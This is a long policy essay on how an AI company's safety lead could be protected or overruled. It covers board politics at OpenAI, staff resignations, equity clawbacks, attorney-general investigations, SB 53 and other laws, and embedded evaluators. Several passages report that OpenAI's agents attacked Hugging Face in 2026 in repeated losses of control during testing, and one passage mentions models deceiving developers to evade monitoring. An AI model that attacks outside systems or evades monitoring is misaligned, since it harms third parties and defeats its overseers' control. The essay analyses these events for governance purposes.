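Sutskever had more protection than most safety leads could expect. He was a founder, the chief scientist and joint head of the Superalignment team, and he had a vote on a board that agreed with him. On Friday he had a great deal of the political capital that Yudkowsky thought a safety lead needs, but by Monday he had far too little.

His defeat is only an indirect test of what would happen to a safety lead, because the directors were dismissing a chief executive they didn't trust, not trying to stop a particular model. A board that delayed a model for three months because it had failed specific tests would ask much less of staff. Employees would keep their leader and their shares, and the board could show them the test results. The two delays that OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee requested reportedly met no resistance.

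If the chief executive ignored the order to delay, the board's last resort would still be dismissal, and it would face opposition from the same staff and investor. A chief executive who expects to win that fight has less reason to obey the order.

A safety lead could at least bring the board better evidence. One part of Sutskever's memo, about the model GPT-4 Turbo, accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the DSB, the safety review body that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A lead who had run the tests could have answered questions about the review on the first day, when staff and reporters were asking for reasons.

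The board would also need a successor who had the staff's respect and was willing to stay, a contract for computing power that didn't depend on who ran the company, and enough money to pay people during a crisis. OpenAI's directors chose Murati as successor without making sure of the rest, and replaced her within two days.

### Resignation as the safety staff's own power

Employees can threaten to quit over safety as well as in support of a popular chief executive. Safety researchers have often left OpenAI, but usually one at a time or in small groups. A company can replace five researchers or reassign their work more easily than it can replace 700 people at once.

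Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His resignation therefore doesn't count as a clear protest, although at the trial he called the team's research "the most important work for the long term".

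When OpenAI broke up the team, it moved the remaining members to other groups. Less than two weeks after Leike's criticism, the company announced the first version of its Safety and Security Committee. The resignations may have sped up the announcement, but the board had already promised new committees in March, after the WilmerHale review. Nothing suggests that the remaining researchers got the computing power the team had asked for because of the departures.

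Other senior people left later that year. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over much of the alignment work, went to Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and the company dissolved his team. Lilian Weng, a vice-president responsible for safety research, left in November. They gave various reasons, including a wish to do different work, so it would be wrong to count every departure as an objection to a decision.

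In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure, days before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The coalition Not For Private Gain listed the announcement among the warning signs before the attack. It is weak evidence, because the announcement alone doesn't show that he had foreseen the attack or had lost an argument about monitoring. By September Saachi Jain held the post and publicly defended the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI still had a safety leader willing to support a delay.

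The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" also dates from July 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing its training, but it gave the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible critical cyber capabilities as its reasons. A letter from staff may make managers more willing to accept a slowdown they are already considering. The timing doesn't prove that it did so here, since the attack alone would have given OpenAI a strong reason to slow down.

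The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October published their open letter afterwards, when they could no longer threaten to resign. The employees' letter of 2023 had power because the people who signed it still worked at OpenAI, made a specific demand and had other jobs to go to.

Safety staff could copy some of this. They could agree in advance to resign together if the company released a model that had failed a named test. The agreement would take effect only if, say, 40 of the 50 people able to run the company's safety tests signed it, so nobody would risk leaving alone. Another employer or a fund could promise to pay them for a year. The threat would be strongest if the company couldn't lawfully or safely launch without their work.

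If the employees most worried about a company's models threaten to resign, the company may let them go. They would then no longer see the test results or argue in its meetings, and the staff who remained would be, on average, less worried. Those who moved to a competitor might make its systems safer, but they would also help it compete.

### The price of leaving

AI companies pay staff much of their income in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. She gives up more if the company's value rises, so leaving costs employees the most at the companies that are doing best.

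Another AI company may replace her lost shares to recruit her, but a university, a regulator or a campaign group usually can't. Resigning therefore costs her more if she wants to criticise the industry from outside than if she joins a competitor.

OpenAI once put vested shares at risk too. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher in the example would have risked the remaining $1.5 million by speaking freely, bringing the possible loss from leaving to the full $4 million.

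Control over share sales added to the pressure. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could normally turn them into cash only in sales the company organised. Vox found that OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former staff from those sales, so a former employee could own valuable shares and have no way to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, according to The New York Times. Few people would accept such a loss, and the public could not know how many others had stayed silent to avoid it.

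After Vox's report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, with his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. It dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo did not lose his shares.

This is the clearest change that followed any of the departures. It came within days, and OpenAI was plainly responding to the published documents. Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the terms, but much of the exposure came from leaked documents and press attention. The change made it easier for former staff to speak but gave them no new authority over training or releases.

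In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticizing a company over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

Shares can keep former employees quiet even without such an agreement. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left. Someone in that position is free to criticise the company but loses money if the criticism delays a profitable product. To avoid this conflict, a safety lead could negotiate for cash instead of shares, or for the right to sell their shares when they leave.

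## Attorneys general, courts, auditors and safety laws as enforcers

Many of the AI industry's safety promises give no one outside the company the right to step in when a safety lead is overruled. If only the companies that made a promise can enforce it, they can waive it once keeping it hurts their business. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training by amending its own policy, and OpenAI and Microsoft ended their AGI clause by mutual agreement.

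### What the attorneys general can see and order

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so neither official has the same authority over its mission.

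Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the 21-day notice period for major changes to OpenAI's structure doesn't start until the notice contains all material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also hand over the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right, so state lawyers should be able to read terms that aren't public.

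Most of these rights concern changes to OpenAI's structure. A chief executive who rejects a safety lead's objection doesn't change the structure, so OpenAI doesn't have to notify anyone. The dispute might come up at a quarterly meeting, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to mention it, and the launch could already have happened by then.

The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI released a model that the SSC had refused to approve, California could ask a judge to enforce the approval right and would have a strong case. But if the SSC had approved the model over the safety lead's objection, OpenAI would not have broken any promise about who decides.

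### After the Hugging Face attack

Officials in other states acted first. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, two weeks after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against frontier work without third-party oversight.

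The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and its board members. The Attorney General asks for the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those names could help an overruled safety lead, because the Attorney General would learn of the objection and could ask who rejected it. They could also expose employees who had complained in confidence.

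Both officials who negotiated the 2025 agreements have acted too. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, which it called part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena. California sued on 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

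California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It did not sue for breach of the 2025 memorandum. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These claims can cover a decision by ordinary staff to keep a leaky test running, which the directors' duty to consider only the mission does not.

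California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by the Foundation and one by the company, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations in other ways, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would almost certainly matter more to the company.

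An investigator may receive little of the evidence it requests. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A judge can order a company to comply, but the two sides may spend months arguing over what the subpoena covers.

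### Musk v. Altman and who may enforce a mission

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor, rather than an attorney general, could hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed that its leaders had breached a charitable trust, which is a binding duty to use gifts for the purpose the donors intended. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves by building a commercial company on the charity's work.

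Musk filed the federal case in August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Musk lost because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's founders created a binding charitable trust and, if they did, whether the company's leaders breached it. Even if Musk won an appeal on timing, those questions would still have to be decided.

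American law usually leaves enforcing a charity's purpose to the attorney general, so that someone who once gave $20 can't sue over the charity's strategy. To sue, a donor generally needs some further right, such as a written condition on the gift. Musk had no such right when he sued OpenAI. His case still reached trial, but few donors could pay for one like it. He also owned a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

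A director who disagrees with the board may have a better claim than a donor, depending on the state. California law lets directors of its nonprofits sue over a breach of charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a director who has sued can continue after losing her seat, so a board can't end the case by removing her. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), which concerned a for-profit company, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on the company's behalf merely because he was a director. If the rest of the Foundation's board overruled Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, either would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act. A safety lead who is only an employee is in an even weaker position.

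Musk lost the lawsuit, but it produced sworn testimony from OpenAI insiders, including Ilya Sutskever and Kolter, that regulators and journalists can use.

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes previously voluntary safety frameworks a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

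| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
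| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Express power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules. If a developer's framework lets the chief executive decide after hearing the safety lead's advice, the chief executive can launch against that advice without breaking the law. If the framework requires the safety lead's signature, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a launch without it. A safety lead therefore has good reason to get their right to refuse a launch written into the published framework.

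The company can later remove that right, because SB 53 allows it to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since each one is another promise the company could break. The framework OpenAI wrote for SB 53 omits the company's promise to halt development at the Critical level. But the law does require a company that weakens its framework to do so publicly, and it prohibits the company from claiming to follow a rule that it ignores.

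Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has broken its framework. Not For Private Gain noted that some critics thought OpenAI had violated California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It is also debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack apparently hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

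The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A safety lead could then have told the board that a launch was illegal, even if the company's framework allowed it. The governor and legislature dropped this ban when they revised the law to resemble California's.

Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find that managers had skipped a required review or left the safety lead's report out of the file. But if managers skipped a review in February, the auditor might not report it until the following winter, long after the company had released the model.

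The European Union can intervene more directly. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the Commission agreed with a safety lead who had been overruled, it could reverse the company's decision to sell the model in Europe. It would have less control over a model used only in the company's American laboratories, or over weights that people had already downloaded.

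The EU's code of practice also asks developers who sign it to make particular people responsible for managing systemic risks and to give them enough money, staff, computing power and information. This would help a safety lead do the job, but it doesn't give the lead the final decision.

### Protection for the person who objects

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a safety lead. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager above them about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

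Suppose a safety lead warns the chief executive that a new model could help someone kill hundreds of people, and the company fires the lead two weeks later. If the lead shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the lead anyway for a legitimate reason. The lead can ask for a court order against the retaliation and recover legal fees, but the company can launch the model in the meantime.

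SB 53 might protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October. A court would have to decide what they had disclosed and to whom, because the law protects reports to officials and managers but not open letters to the public. OpenAI would presumably repeat its claim that they had broken rules on sensitive information, and the law would require it to support that claim with strong evidence.

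Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers, update them monthly on the investigation and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. This partly addresses the problem Helen Toner described, in which OpenAI's board depended on the chief executive for information, but a quarterly report would still come too late for most launches.

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who object to or refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This could protect a safety lead who refuses to sign an approval form. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

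### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so companies that had none have more to do to meet it.

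A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. California's lawsuit alleges, in part, that OpenAI misleadingly gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, described the agency's probe of OpenAI and other developers as likely to escalate. A company could reduce this risk by keeping its promises vague, as the phrase "robust internal controls" already is.

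Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could question decisions much sooner than an auditor. For example, one could have asked OpenAI's staff on 27 June why they didn't need to stop the cybersecurity evaluation, while an annual auditor might have read about that decision months later.

To be useful, the evaluators would need to see test results, monitoring logs and the models themselves during training. They would also need the right to speak to directors without a manager present, and preferably to a regulator. Because the promises are voluntary, each company can limit what its evaluators see and publish, or ask them to leave. A contract could prevent this by guaranteeing access for two years and requiring the company to tell the attorney general if it dismisses an evaluator early.

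Even a well-placed evaluator couldn't stop a launch without veto power. But if the evaluator confirmed the safety lead's findings, the directors would find it harder to believe a chief executive who said the lead objects to everything.

### Secrecy, cost, capture and speed

Developers have good reason to worry that an outside evaluator could leak a training method worth billions of dollars or a description of how to make a model attack a network. Companies can limit this risk by having evaluators work on company machines and by giving sensitive details only to officials. SB 53 already lets companies remove trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish. If they remove too much, the public can't check anything, and California's complaint suggests that even officials can end up with little information.

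Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford an annual audit, and a delayed launch would usually cost it much more. The burden grows if every state writes different rules, which is one argument for a national law. In September 2026, California's attorney general and a bipartisan group of colleagues asked Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately. Trump has tried to block state AI safety laws with an executive order. Federal lawsuits or a new act of Congress could overturn those laws, but an order can't do so by itself.

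The people who check a company may also come to depend on it. Auditors want to be hired again, and attorneys general have to win elections. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the state's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general. The advertising shows that companies or their allies can try to influence who holds the office, but it doesn't show that the industry influenced any investigation. Delaware served its subpoena on OpenAI after the report appeared.

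An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors more honest. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could assign AI auditors in the same way, although a judgement about alignment is much harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

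Speed is the hardest problem. Between OpenAI's disclosure in July and California's lawsuit in November, the company released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor. In an emergency, judges can sometimes act within a day, but somebody has to tell them about the danger and show that the company is probably breaking the law. A safety lead can warn the attorney general, and SB 53 protects a lead who does. The attorney general could then ask for an emergency order if OpenAI was about to release a model without the SSC's approval. If the company had followed its own rules and the directors simply disagreed with the lead, a judge would have much less reason to stop the launch.
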